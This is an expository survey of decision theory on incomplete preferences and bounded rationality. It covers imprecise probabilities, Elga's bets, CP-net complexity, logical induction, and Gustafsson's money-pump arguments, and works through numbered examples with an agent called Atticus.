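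| Chance of rain | Dry bet | Rain bet | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

Each bet has a negative expected value at one end of the range, so the person may refuse it under unanimity. Refusing both means passing up a certain $5. An agent with a single probability would never refuse both, because it would refuse the dry bet only if its probability of rain were at least 60%, and the rain bet only if it were at most 40%. Elga finds it obvious that refusing both is irrational, and admits to having no further argument for this. As with Atticus's $2, the agent loses no money but follows a dominated plan.

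The agent might instead rank its options by betting as if its probability were the midpoint of its range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45. But anyone who thinks the evidence is too weak to support an exact probability should be just as suspicious of an exact price.

The midpoint rule can also lead an agent to make bets that no agent with a single probability function would make, a defect that Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits to Sarah Moss. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the three horses in a race, so its probability that any given horse wins ranges from 0 to 1. The midpoint rule values a $1 ticket on each horse at 50 cents. If the agent prices the tickets separately, it will buy all three at 45 cents each, spending $1.35 on a set that is certain to pay exactly $1.

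Another possibility is that acting changes the agent's beliefs. Refusing the dry bet might narrow its range to between 60% and 80%, so that it would then accept the rain bet. Elga objects that, by the same reasoning, choosing to wear a rain poncho would make people more confident of rain, even though they had learned nothing about the weather.

Other proposals apply to the whole sequence of choices. One is that a rational agent refuses the dry bet only while planning to accept the rain bet, and then carries out the plan. Another is that refusing both bets is irrational as a sequence, even though each refusal is permissible by itself. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When Sally considers the rain bet, her beliefs and her possible gains and losses are the same whether or not she has just refused the dry bet. Elga concludes that refusing the rain bet can't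 be irrational in one case and permissible in the other. Elga also finds a rule against breaking plans implausible unless Sally minds breaking them.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. The case of Sally does depend on the substantial assumption that only the consequences still to come can bear on a choice. Bewley's agent rejects this assumption. It would take both bets, since this is the only plan that is better, on every probability function, than not betting. When the rain bet came, it would treat that plan as its status quo. If it applied inertia to each bet separately, it would refuse both. Bewley proved that an agent can apply inertia at every step and still follow an undominated plan if, among other conditions, the new options depend on independent events. Elga's two bets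 depend on the same event, and no plan for them is both undominated and consistent with inertia at every step.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Bradley and Steele's objection that a similar argument would show that no two goods are incommensurable. This seems right. Atticus in the earlier example passed up $2 without any uncertainty about the facts, so if Elga's argument works, it counts against any gap in an agent's ranking.

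Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed to a rule that does prevent the agent from refusing both bets. Under this rule, the agent chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Looking ahead, the agent sees that if it takes the dry bet, it will also take the rain bet, because this turns a possible −$5 into a certain $5. If it refuses the dry bet, it will refuse the rain bet too and get nothing. It therefore takes both. Elga accepted the correction.

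But an agent that follows this rule has no gaps in its ranking to explain, because it ranks every option by its lowest expected value. For Atticus, that value is 10 for A and 6 for B. If Atticus held B, it would pay up to 4 to swap it for A.

### Paying to avoid free information

Good's theorem, that free information never has a negative expected value, assumes definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* describes two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how many of each are in either urn. A coin toss selects an urn, and the agent may bet that a marble drawn from it will be black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't. The chance of black is one half however the marbles are divided between the urns, so the bet is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, and the agent takes it.

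Suppose the agent can first learn, for free, which urn the coin selected. Whichever urn it is, the chance of black could then be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. Learning the urn thus turns a definite probability into a range, an effect known as dilation. An agent that goes by the lowest expected value will refuse the bet once it knows the urn. Because it foresees that it would then get 0 instead of the bet's original expected value of 1, it is willing to pay anything less than 1 to stay ignorant.

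Each probability function on its own still obeys Good's theorem. Suppose a committee has two members, Mrs. Black, who thinks all the black marbles are in the left urn, and Mr. White, who thinks they are all in the right one. If Mrs. Black were in charge, she would want to know the urn, because she could then bet on the left urn and decline on the right, for an expected payoff of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. Mr. White would expect the same payoff from the opposite policy. But neither is in charge, and once they learn the urn, they are certain to disagree about whether to bet. Neither can therefore count on the later choice being the one they would make, as Good's theorem requires.

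The unanimity rule alone doesn't determine what the committee will do when its members disagree. Mrs. Black may value learning at −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on how the committee resolves its later disagreements. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant would give her slightly less than 1, so neither option is clearly better. Bradley and Steele prove that, in general, unanimity sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free information but never requires it. They argue that no plausible rule for indefinite beliefs does better.

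Adding the status quo rule makes the problem worse. An agent that follows this rule knows it will refuse the bet once it learns the urn, because the bet will no longer be better than nothing on every function. Learning is therefore worth 0, while paying a fee of 0.1 to stay ignorant is worth 0.9, so paying is better on every function. The agent can avoid the problem by choosing a whole plan, since "learn the urn and bet on black anyway" is worth 1 on every function.

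Much ordinary information doesn't have this effect. The review of B is worth at least 1 to Atticus at every probability from 0.3 to 0.7, because for each verdict, one option is best under all the functions. Atticus would therefore pay for that review.

### Does unanimity discard evidence?

In 2025 and 2026, people trying to compare the long-term effects of charitable work debated whether requiring unanimity means ignoring evidence they could use. Critics object that a few extreme functions can block a ranking that nearly all the others support. Small changes to the range can also matter too much. If the chance that B is worth 20 runs from 0.49 to 0.95, B's lowest value is 9.8 and Atticus can't rank it against A. If the range starts at 0.51, B is better than A on every function. Yet when evidence is thin, nobody could say which of the two lower limits it supports.

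One alternative is to let preferences come in degrees. *Preferences with grades of indecisiveness*, by Minardi and Savochkin, makes the strength of a preference depend on a measure of the set of beliefs that support it. If we measure Atticus's beliefs by length along the range from 0.3 to 0.7, half of the range favors B over A. The share rises to 62.5% with $1 added to B and to 75% with $2 added. Requiring unanimity yields no preference in any of these cases.

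Defenders of unanimity reply that each function is one way of making the same incomplete evidence precise, and that the evidence doesn't indicate how much weight each deserves, so the functions shouldn't be counted like votes. The shares also depend on how we measure the range. If we used odds instead of probabilities, the share favoring B plus $1 would be about 80% instead of 62.5%. Atticus also takes the extra dollar into account, since it raises B's value on every function and counts toward the $4 needed to match A at the lowest probability.

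Two of the obvious graded rules also have problems. Trading whenever more than half of the set favors a trade is a form of majority voting, so it can lead an agent to trade in a cycle. Comparing the midpoints of two options' ranges can give a ranking that reverses when the same item is added to both options. In the horse race, a $1 ticket on the first horse has a midpoint of 50 cents, so it ranks above a certain 40 cents. Adding a ticket on the second horse to both options reverses this ranking. The two tickets together pay either nothing or $1, so their midpoint is still 50 cents, but the second ticket plus 40 cents has a midpoint of 90 cents.

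If the evidence supports weights for the different probability functions, requiring unanimity ignores that evidence. But an agent with a full set of weights could average the functions and rank all its options. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues for a precise view of roughly this kind. Choosing 0.3 and 0.7 as the limits seems as arbitrary as choosing a single probability, and Carr proposes that an agent with poor evidence should instead be uncertain about what to believe. The critics therefore need evidence that supports some comparisons of weight but not a complete set of weights.

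### Which guarantees hold

The coherence guarantees depend on how the agent chooses. The table assumes that it knows in advance which offers it may receive.

| How the agent chooses | No sure loss | No dominated plan | One utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo rule, one offer at a time | Yes | No | No |
| Status quo rule, working backward | No | No | No |
| Highest minimum, working backward | No | No | No |
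| Undominated plan, carried out in full | Yes | Yes | Only within a plan |
| One fixed probability from the range, planning ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that takes one offer at a time is safe from a sure loss even if it learns things between trades. Each trade has a positive expected gain on every function, so the whole series does too, which would be impossible if a loss were certain. An agent that works backward loses this protection because it may pay to avoid information, as in the urn example, and end up paying for a bet it could have made for free.

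Ranking options by their minimum expected value gives Atticus a complete order, but not one that fits expected utility. Atticus values a ticket that pays 20 if B is good at 6, and also values a ticket that pays 20 if B is bad at 6. Together the tickets are certain to pay 20, so if Atticus used a single probability that B is good, their separate values would add up to 20 rather than 12.

Fixing one probability restores everything but eliminates the gap.

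An agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid sure losses by carrying out an undominated plan. If it can also randomize, any such plan maximizes expected utility under at least one probability function in its set. Taking both of Elga's bets, for instance, is best if the chance of rain is 50%. An observer who watched the agent carry out a single plan couldn't tell it from an agent with definite probabilities. Its choices depart from expected utility only across separate problems, as when it keeps A instead of taking B plus $1 in one, and keeps B instead of taking A plus $1 in another.

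## Comparisons the agent has not computed

An agent may have all the evidence it needs to rank its options but not yet have worked out what follows from it. This differs from having beliefs too indefinite to rank the options, a problem that better evidence can help with. A chess player, for example, can see every piece on the board and still not know which of two moves is stronger, although the position and the rules determine the answer.

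### Simple rules, hard comparisons

A few easy preferences can fix an order that is very hard to work out. Boutilier and colleagues introduced a standard way of writing such preferences in 1999, the conditional preference network or CP-net. It describes each option by a list of features and ranks the values of one feature at a time, other things being equal. Suppose an agent orders a pizza and a drink by these rules:

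1. A thin crust is better than a thick one.
2. On a thin crust, mushroom is better than pepperoni. On a thick crust, pepperoni is better.
3. With pepperoni, beer is better than wine. With mushroom, wine is better.

*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "improving flip" for a change that one of the rules favors. One meal ranks above another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second meal to the first.

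The three features make eight possible meals and 28 pairs of meals, of which the rules rank 12 directly. Consider a thin mushroom pizza with beer and a thick mushroom pizza with wine. The first has the better crust and the second has the better drink, and no rule weighs crusts against drinks. Yet the rules do rank the two, by way of pepperoni:

thick, mushroom, wine → thick, pepperoni, wine → thick, pepperoni, beer → thin, pepperoni, beer → thin, mushroom, beer.

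Every step is an improvement, so the thin pizza with beer is better. Both meals have mushrooms, but the agent has to change the topping and change it back to find out which meal is better. It can rank 15 more pairs with chains like this one. The only pair left is a thick pepperoni pizza with beer and a thin pepperoni pizza with wine. No chain connects them in either direction, so the agent could not rank them however long it spent on the problem.

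With twenty features there are more than a million meals, and a chain can pass through many of them. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that deciding whether one option ranks above another in a CP-net is, in general, PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially long. The proof uses the problem's similarity to planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. The pizza rules are an easier case, because the crust affects the topping and the topping affects the drink, but nothing affects the crust. When the influences don't form a cycle, and under some further assumptions, a computer can at least check a proposed answer quickly, and sometimes find one quickly too.

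Influences that run in a circle can still be sensible. A diner may prefer meat when the wine is red and fish when it is white, and also prefer red wine with meat and white wine with fish. But suppose the diner instead preferred white wine with meat and red with fish. Starting from fish and red wine, the diner would swap the fish for meat, the red for white, the meat for fish and the white for red. Each swap is an improvement, yet the last one restores the original meal, so a vendor could charge for all four. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that checking a set of rules for such cycles is also PSPACE-complete. An agent may therefore be open to a money pump without being able to find out, although a vendor would have the same trouble finding it.

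### Stopping a calculation early

Many calculations give a rough answer quickly and a better one later. Suppose Atticus estimates the value of its options in successive passes, and each pass gives every option a range certain to contain its true value. Atticus ranks one option above another when the first option's range lies entirely above the second's.

| Option | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
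|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to 12 | 7 to 9 | 8 |
| B | 8 to 15 | 10 to 13 | 12 |
| C | 1 to 7 | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| D | 9 to 14 | 11 to 12 | 11 |

After the first pass, the ranges for A and B overlap, so Atticus doesn't rank them. Its only rankings are B above C and D above C. After the second pass, A is worth at most 9 and B at least 10, so Atticus ranks B above A. It also ranks D above A and A above C, leaving only B and D to be ranked after the third pass. Atticus never takes back a ranking, because each range lies inside the one before it. In Abul Naga and Papi's model of learning, each stage adds exactly one ranking, but here the second pass adds three.

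If B and D were worth exactly the same, and each pass only halved the width of the ranges, Atticus would never find out that the two options were equal.

The rule also needs to change so that Atticus compares options by the difference between their values. After the first pass, B is worth 8 to 15 and B plus $1 is worth 9 to 16. These ranges overlap, so an agent that compared only the ranges wouldn't see that the extra dollar was an improvement. The difference between the two options is exactly $1 whatever B is worth.

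With that repair, the unfinished calculation produces the same kind of order as a committee. Atticus ranks B plus $1 above B and A plus $1 above A, but it can't rank B plus $1 against A, or A plus $1 against B. B would need more than $4 extra to beat A for certain, and A would need more than $9 extra to beat B. A committee of two can represent this order if one member values A at 12 and B at 8, and the other values A at 6 and B at 15. The second pass rules out both members' estimates, and B is worth more than A in every estimate that remains.

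Now suppose Atticus holds A, and the vendor offers B plus $1 for A, then A plus $2 for B plus $1. After one pass, the first trade could bring anything from a loss of 3 to a gain of 10. Under the status quo rule, Atticus refuses that trade and misses the $2, although it can see without calculation that A plus $2 is better than A.

After a second pass, the first trade is sure to gain between 2 and 7, so Atticus accepts it. The second trade would then lose between 0 and 5, so Atticus declines it and keeps B plus $1. It does at least as well as if it had taken both trades, and possibly up to 5 better.

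The status quo rule still protects Atticus from a sure loss as long as the ranges are correct, even if Atticus keeps calculating between trades. If the ranges are only good guesses, Atticus may pay to swap and then pay to swap back, as it did after the misleading review.

After the first pass, the midpoints are 9 for A and 11.5 for B, so an agent willing to act on those estimates would choose B immediately, without waiting for the ranges to separate. The agent fails to rank A and B because it hasn't finished the calculation and won't act on an estimate.

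### When thinking has a cost

It seems natural to explain that refusal by the cost of thinking. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, treat an agent as choosing an algorithm instead of an action. If we leave out whatever the agent is told at the start, the expected utility of an algorithm M is

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s) × u(s, M(s), C(M, s)).

The sum runs over the possible states s. M(s) is the action that M produces in state s, C(M, s) measures the resources M uses in that state, and u depends on s, M(s) and C(M, s).

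In Halpern and Pass's main example, a person wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime and loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, but can also pass and receive $1. They expect many people to pass unless the number is easy. But passing is hard to justify for someone who cares only about expected money, because guessing is better whenever the person is more than 50.05% confident in the answer. Fewer than 4% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰, the limit in the formal version of the example, are prime. For a number picked at random from that range, answering "not prime" without any thought would win more than $900 on average. Passing makes sense if the person is risk-averse or suspects that the number was chosen to be tricky.

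Halpern and Pass have to allow for impossible states to describe such an agent. A prime number is necessarily prime, but an agent that hasn't checked must still give some probability to its not being prime. The two members of Atticus's committee stand for states of this kind, since at least one of them holds a mathematically false view about A and B.

Suppose that after its first pass, Atticus thinks there is a 3/4 chance that B is better than A by 5 and a 1/4 chance that it is worse by 3. Swapping A for B now has an expected gain of 3. Finishing the calculation first would raise this to ¾ × 5 = 3.75, because Atticus would swap only if B turned out to be better. Finishing is therefore worth 0.75. If it takes time and effort that Atticus values at 1, Atticus should swap without finishing, so the effort of thinking doesn't justify refusing the trade.

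Halpern and Pass do derive a bias toward the status quo, but they also assume that the agent can choose only the status quo or an option it has analyzed. Their example comes from the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who found that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those already in a plan chose the new ones much less often than new arrivals did. Someone who is fairly happy with a plan may reasonably decide that studying the others isn't worth the trouble.

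That restriction can make an ordinary expected-utility agent look as though it has a gap in its preferences. Suppose Atticus knows from experience that A is worth $10, while B is equally likely to be worth $6 or $14, and finding out which costs $3. The expected gain from analyzing B is ½ × $4 = $2, so Atticus keeps A without analyzing B. Adding $1 to B raises the expected gain to $2.50, which is still less than the cost. If Atticus had experience of B instead, it might refuse A plus $1 for the same reason. But B plus $1 is worth $11 on average, so Atticus would do better to take it without analyzing it. The restriction costs Atticus $1 of expected value, which it might accept if it distrusted the vendor.

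When thinking takes effort, an agent's ranking can also depend on the order in which it considers the evidence. Suppose that each piece of evidence about two careers is right two times out of three, and that a person stops reading once the odds reach 4 to 1 for either career. One person starts at 2 to 1 in favor of law and another at 2 to 1 in favor of music. The evidence favors law, then music, then music again. The first person reaches 4 to 1 for law after one item and stops. The second reads all three and ends at 4 to 1 for music. Halpern and Pass use this mechanism to explain how people given the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) reviews a different approach, which ignores the effort of thinking but models the agent as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. This approach produces the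 same kind of polarization.

An agent that has to compute can also use information that the usual theory treats as worthless. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number, worth $1 million to the agent, locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits of the combination reveal nothing about the secret number, so they have no value by the standard measure. But knowing them cuts the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, so anyone who wanted the secret would pay to learn them.

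### How fine a ranking is worth having

No agent can store or compute values to unlimited precision. According to one argument in the online debate about incomplete preferences, this leaves every real agent with small gaps in its preferences. A more precise version of the agent would do better by the agent's own standards, but the gaps do so little harm that closing them would usually be a waste of effort.

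Whether this is right depends on how often the agent has to choose. If a coarse scale costs an agent at most a cent per choice, the agent loses at most $1 over a hundred choices and shouldn't pay $5 for a finer scale. A trading firm that makes ten million such choices could lose $100,000, so it should pay the $5. The argument also covers only small amounts. It can explain why an extra dollar doesn't settle a choice between two careers, but if an extra $20,000 doesn't settle it either, a closer comparison would probably be worth its cost.

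Limited precision doesn't have to produce gaps either. An agent that rounds every value to the nearest dollar treats options with the same rounded value as tied, so its order is complete. An agent with limited precision has gaps only if it keeps track of its margin of error and declines to rank options whose values differ by less than that margin, much like an agent that can't notice small differences.

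Michael Mandler's work suggests that choosing with a complete ranking often takes less effort than choosing without one. *Rational agents are the quickest* (Mandler 2015) models an agent that goes through a list of criteria, where the first criterion that ranks two options decides between them. Each criterion can draw only a limited number of distinctions. Whatever the limit, an agent with complete and transitive preferences can make its choices with the smallest possible number of criteria. For any other preferences, there is some limit at which the agent needs more criteria than that.

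*Coarse, efficient decision-making* (Mandler, 2018) gives the example of choosing among 24 movies. Judging every pair separately takes 276 comparisons, and an agent that uses transitivity to skip some of them still needs about 110. If the agent instead sorts the movies by four genres, three kinds of director and two kinds of actor, it can distinguish 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 kinds of movie with ten comparisons (six between genres, three between kinds of director and one between kinds of actor). Five yes-or-no criteria would distinguish 32 kinds of movie with only five comparisons.

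Another advantage of yes-or-no criteria is that weighted votes between pairs of movies always produce a complete and transitive order. If a movie's score is the total weight of the criteria it satisfies, the movie with the higher score wins each vote, because the criteria that both movies satisfy cancel out. Criteria with three or more levels can produce voting cycles like the one with pepperoni, mushroom and olives.

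An agent may rank one pizza above another only if the first has all of the second's toppings and at least one more. Such an agent already judges each topping separately, so it would need only one weight per topping to compare any two pizzas, however many there were. Limited computing power is therefore a weak explanation when an agent fails to rank most of a large set of options, at least when the options share a few features.

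Mandler's argument depends on how much effort it takes to find a new criterion. If it takes enough, an agent does better to refine the criteria it already has. An agent can also complete its order with little effort and still get it wrong. Arbitrary weights would give the pizza eater a complete ranking, but it might then trade pizzas for ones it would have ranked lower if it had thought for longer.

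### The vendor who has calculated more

Standard decision theory assumes that the agent has already done all its calculations, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, originally 1967) considers someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

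An agent that obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of every mathematical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so the agent must be just as sure of the digit.

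The usual argument for obeying those laws is that an agent that breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose. But anyone who knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't can also offer it a bet that is certain to lose. If an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the digit is a 7, it will sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it is. If the digit is a 7, the agent is certain to lose 90 cents, because the digit could not have been anything else.

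A vendor can also profit without knowing the answer. Suppose an agent charges 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if some large number is prime, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is the product of two smaller ones. One of the two must pay, so a vendor who notices this can buy both for 80 cents and collect $1. This connection is easy to spot, but finding others can be as hard as proving a theorem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says more generally that we can't expect estimates based on limited computation to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

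An agent that trades only when its calculations show that the trade is good is safe from both vendors. It knows only that each ticket is worth between nothing and $1, so it won't sell one for less than $1. It will also turn down many good bets. The gap in its ranking gives it some protection against those who calculate faster, while an agent that puts a price on everything needs another form of protection.

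Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, keep expected-utility theory but divide the agent's beliefs into fragments. A single state of mind contains several sets of probabilities, each used for particular kinds of choice, and further obvious logical facts become available to the agent when its attention shifts. This differs from a committee because the agent uses only one fragment for each choice and the others cannot veto it.

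### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the ban on Dutch books with a weaker condition that a computer can meet. They treat the agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Each day the agent publishes new prices, and a slow, reliable process proves a few more theorems. Traders are programs that buy and sell at the agent's prices.

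A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can do this, where polynomial-time means that the trader's computing time on day n is at most a polynomial in n.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), the full account of the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. For any one trader, there are prices at which it has no reason to buy or sell. The program combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has no reason to trade.

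Many good properties follow from this condition. Every price converges, because a trader could otherwise make unlimited money by repeatedly buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. The prices also reflect patterns long before the agent finds proofs of them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones. If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for remote digits. In the long run, today's price is approximately what the agent expects its later price to be, as with an agent that updates by conditionalization.

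Every day, the agent assigns a probability to every claim in its language, including claims it has barely considered. If the values of A and B depend on an unfinished calculation, it can put a probability on each possible result and compare their average values. Limited computing power therefore doesn't have to leave options unranked. The early probabilities may be very poor, though, because the program assigns zero by default to any claim it hasn't yet listed.

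The guarantee is also much weaker than "no sure loss". A trader can win a large but finite amount from the agent, and one with more than polynomial time may go on winning forever. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program uses its resources inefficiently, may take very long to converge, and doesn't make decisions or choose what to think about. ARCHES adds that the theory doesn't specify how much computation a given task needs.

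### Learning which promises to trust

Turning these prices into decisions is hard because an agent never sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoid this problem in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives. The agent faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward from that option.

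The agent also considers a collection of hypotheses. Each of these is a program that recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for following the recommendation. A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises grows without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

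Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate these conditions with bets on the binary digits of π. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment x, which varies from round to round, or receive the value of digit number 2ᵗ, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this hypothesis yields more on average than it promises, so the estimate must also eventually be at least about ½.

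The first condition then requires the agent to actually earn the larger of x and ½ on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the digit when x is below ½ and the payment when x is above ½, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It therefore ends up treating the digit like a coin toss, though it didn't have to at first.

They build such an agent using an auction in which the hypotheses bid for control each round. The winner pays the reward it promised out of its account, makes the choice and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses also get small allowances, so even an unsuccessful one can eventually bid again. Like a committee, this agent contains competing parts, but the auction always has a winner, so disagreement among the parts doesn't force the agent to keep what it has.

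If one option in each round has a guaranteed reward that the agent can verify efficiently, the agent will earn at least the guaranteed amount on average in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. The agent can still make any number of mistakes, provided they become rare enough.

The theory is also myopic. Atticus would learn to collect the $2 if the vendor offered both trades as a package, day after day. But if the vendor offered them in separate rounds, the theory wouldn't require Atticus to give up something good in the first round for the sake of the second. It therefore offers no general protection against dominated plans. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could also make the agent's estimates coherent, as logical induction does.

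More computing power doesn't always settle a comparison. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure ½ and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure ½, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to choose and would then prefer the other, a contradiction. Their agent learns to take the sure ½ almost every time.

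### Tractable choice

These theories describe what an agent can learn eventually, while Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studies what it can do in a reasonable time. A shopper deciding which of 100 products to buy has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible baskets. Camara calls choices tractable if a computer can make them in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

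Suppose first that the items are interchangeable, as the incomes from different investments are. If an agent maximizes expected utility and its choices are tractable, its utility must be a simple sum:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

Such an agent can make each choice separately and ignore the others. The result assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Requiring that choices can be treated separately is a severe restriction. For example, an investor who cares only about total income would have to be indifferent to risk.

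When the items aren't interchangeable, a somewhat larger family of utility functions is tractable, under a stronger conjecture. A consumer might work out which coat and sunscreen to buy for each place they could live, then decide where to live. The number of connections between choices, like the one between home and coat, has to stay small relative to the number of choices.

Most people's goals presumably don't fit either pattern. An agent with such a goal could act on a simpler utility function that fits one, or it could use an approximate method that fits no utility function. Camara proves that, for many goals, the first approach can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result, however small, while the second can guarantee at least half. This proof, too, relies on a conjecture about which problems are hard. An agent with limited time may therefore do better, by its own standards,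 if it gives up the third coherence guarantee and lets its choices fit no single utility function.

Observers may find it hard to tell which approach an agent has taken. Camara cites a result by Echenique and colleagues that if any preferences fit a finite record of a consumer's purchases, then some tractable preferences fit it too.

One objection is that these results depend on the worst case. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, replies with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and settle for a reasonable option. That person would still choose every time, so limited computation would leave no gap in their choices. But their choice would be suboptimal on 1% of problems, and expected-utility theory requires an optimal choice on every problem.

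## Whether gaps make an agent pursue dominated plans

An agent with a gap in its ranking can lose money in two trades. If an agent called Atticus doesn't rank B against either A or A plus $1, it may swap A plus $1 for B and then swap B for A. It would then be a dollar poorer than if it had made neither trade.

Atticus's ranking doesn't require it to make either swap, though, so the scheme is an unreliable way to take its money. If Atticus stops after the first trade, the vendor has only exchanged B for A plus $1. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this kind of money pump "non-forcing". An agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, prefers every trade that leads to its loss. Gustafsson therefore uses the two trades only as a step toward a longer scheme, in which an agent with a gap has to pay.

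### Gustafsson's four offers

The step relies on four premises:

1. It is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, if one knew in advance what all the offers would be.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get from that point on. Options it has already given up don't matter.
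4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, although it may depend on what the agent expects to do.

By the first premise, making both swaps is irrational, so by the second, one of the two swaps must be irrational. It can't be the second swap, because Atticus is then choosing between A and B, which it doesn't rank, and by the third premise the dollar it has already given up is a sunk cost. The first swap must therefore be irrational, and by the fourth premise, it is irrational even if Atticus would have stopped at B.

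Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent doesn't give up an option to reach a later choice that could leave it with something worse but not with anything better. This precaution saves Atticus's dollar but makes Atticus vulnerable to another vendor. Suppose Atticus now holds A plus $2 and knows that this vendor will make up to four offers, each only if Atticus has refused the one before.

| Offer | If Atticus accepts, it ends with | If Atticus refuses |
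|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + $1 | Offer 2 follows |
| 2 | A | Offer 3 follows |
| 3 | B + $1 | Offer 4 follows |
| 4 | B | It keeps A + $2 |

Atticus works backward from the fourth offer, which it might accept or refuse because it doesn't rank B against A plus $2. Accepting the third offer would give it B plus $1. Refusing might leave it with B, which is worse, and couldn't leave it with anything it ranks higher, so it would accept as a precaution. The second offer is then in effect a choice between A and B plus $1, which Atticus doesn't rank either, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with A, which is worse than the A plus $1 it would get by accepting, or with B plus $1, which isn't better. Atticus accepts the first offer and pays a dollar to keep A, although it could have kept A and both dollars by refusing all four offers.

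The argument also assumes that gaps are symmetrical. If an agent still can't rank two options after one is made slightly worse, there must be some way to make the other slightly worse that also leaves them unranked. And it assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, however unlikely. We therefore can't use the argument to estimate how much an agent with gaps should expect to lose, and an agent that never meets such a vendor loses nothing.

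Even an agent that does meet the vendor can avoid the loss if it knows what it would do at the fourth offer. If it always keeps what it has when it can't rank the alternative, it would keep A plus $2 at the end, so it can safely refuse every earlier offer. Gustafsson replies that the premises don't depend on what the agent expects, so refusing the first offer would be irrational even for an agent certain of its habits. This may be a good reply about what rationality requires, but the agent would still avoid the loss.

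Gustafsson also considers a rule that an agent must follow its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. The argument from the four offers would fail if rationality required this, but Gustafsson doubts that it does. At the start, the only reason not to plan on ending with B was that B plus $1 was available. It is no longer available by the fourth offer, so it is hard to see why taking B would be irrational. Defenders of gaps mostly reject the third premise, because they think an agent may take account of what it has given up.

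### Keeping the status quo

An agent's simplest defense against pursuing dominated plans is to keep what it has until someone offers it something unambiguously better, which requires no memory of past offers. Mandler (2005) argues in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* that an agent can choose intransitively and still be rational. Mandler (2025) states more generally in *The Rationality of Choice* that an agent following this rule can always violate completeness or transitivity without making decisions that leave it worse off.

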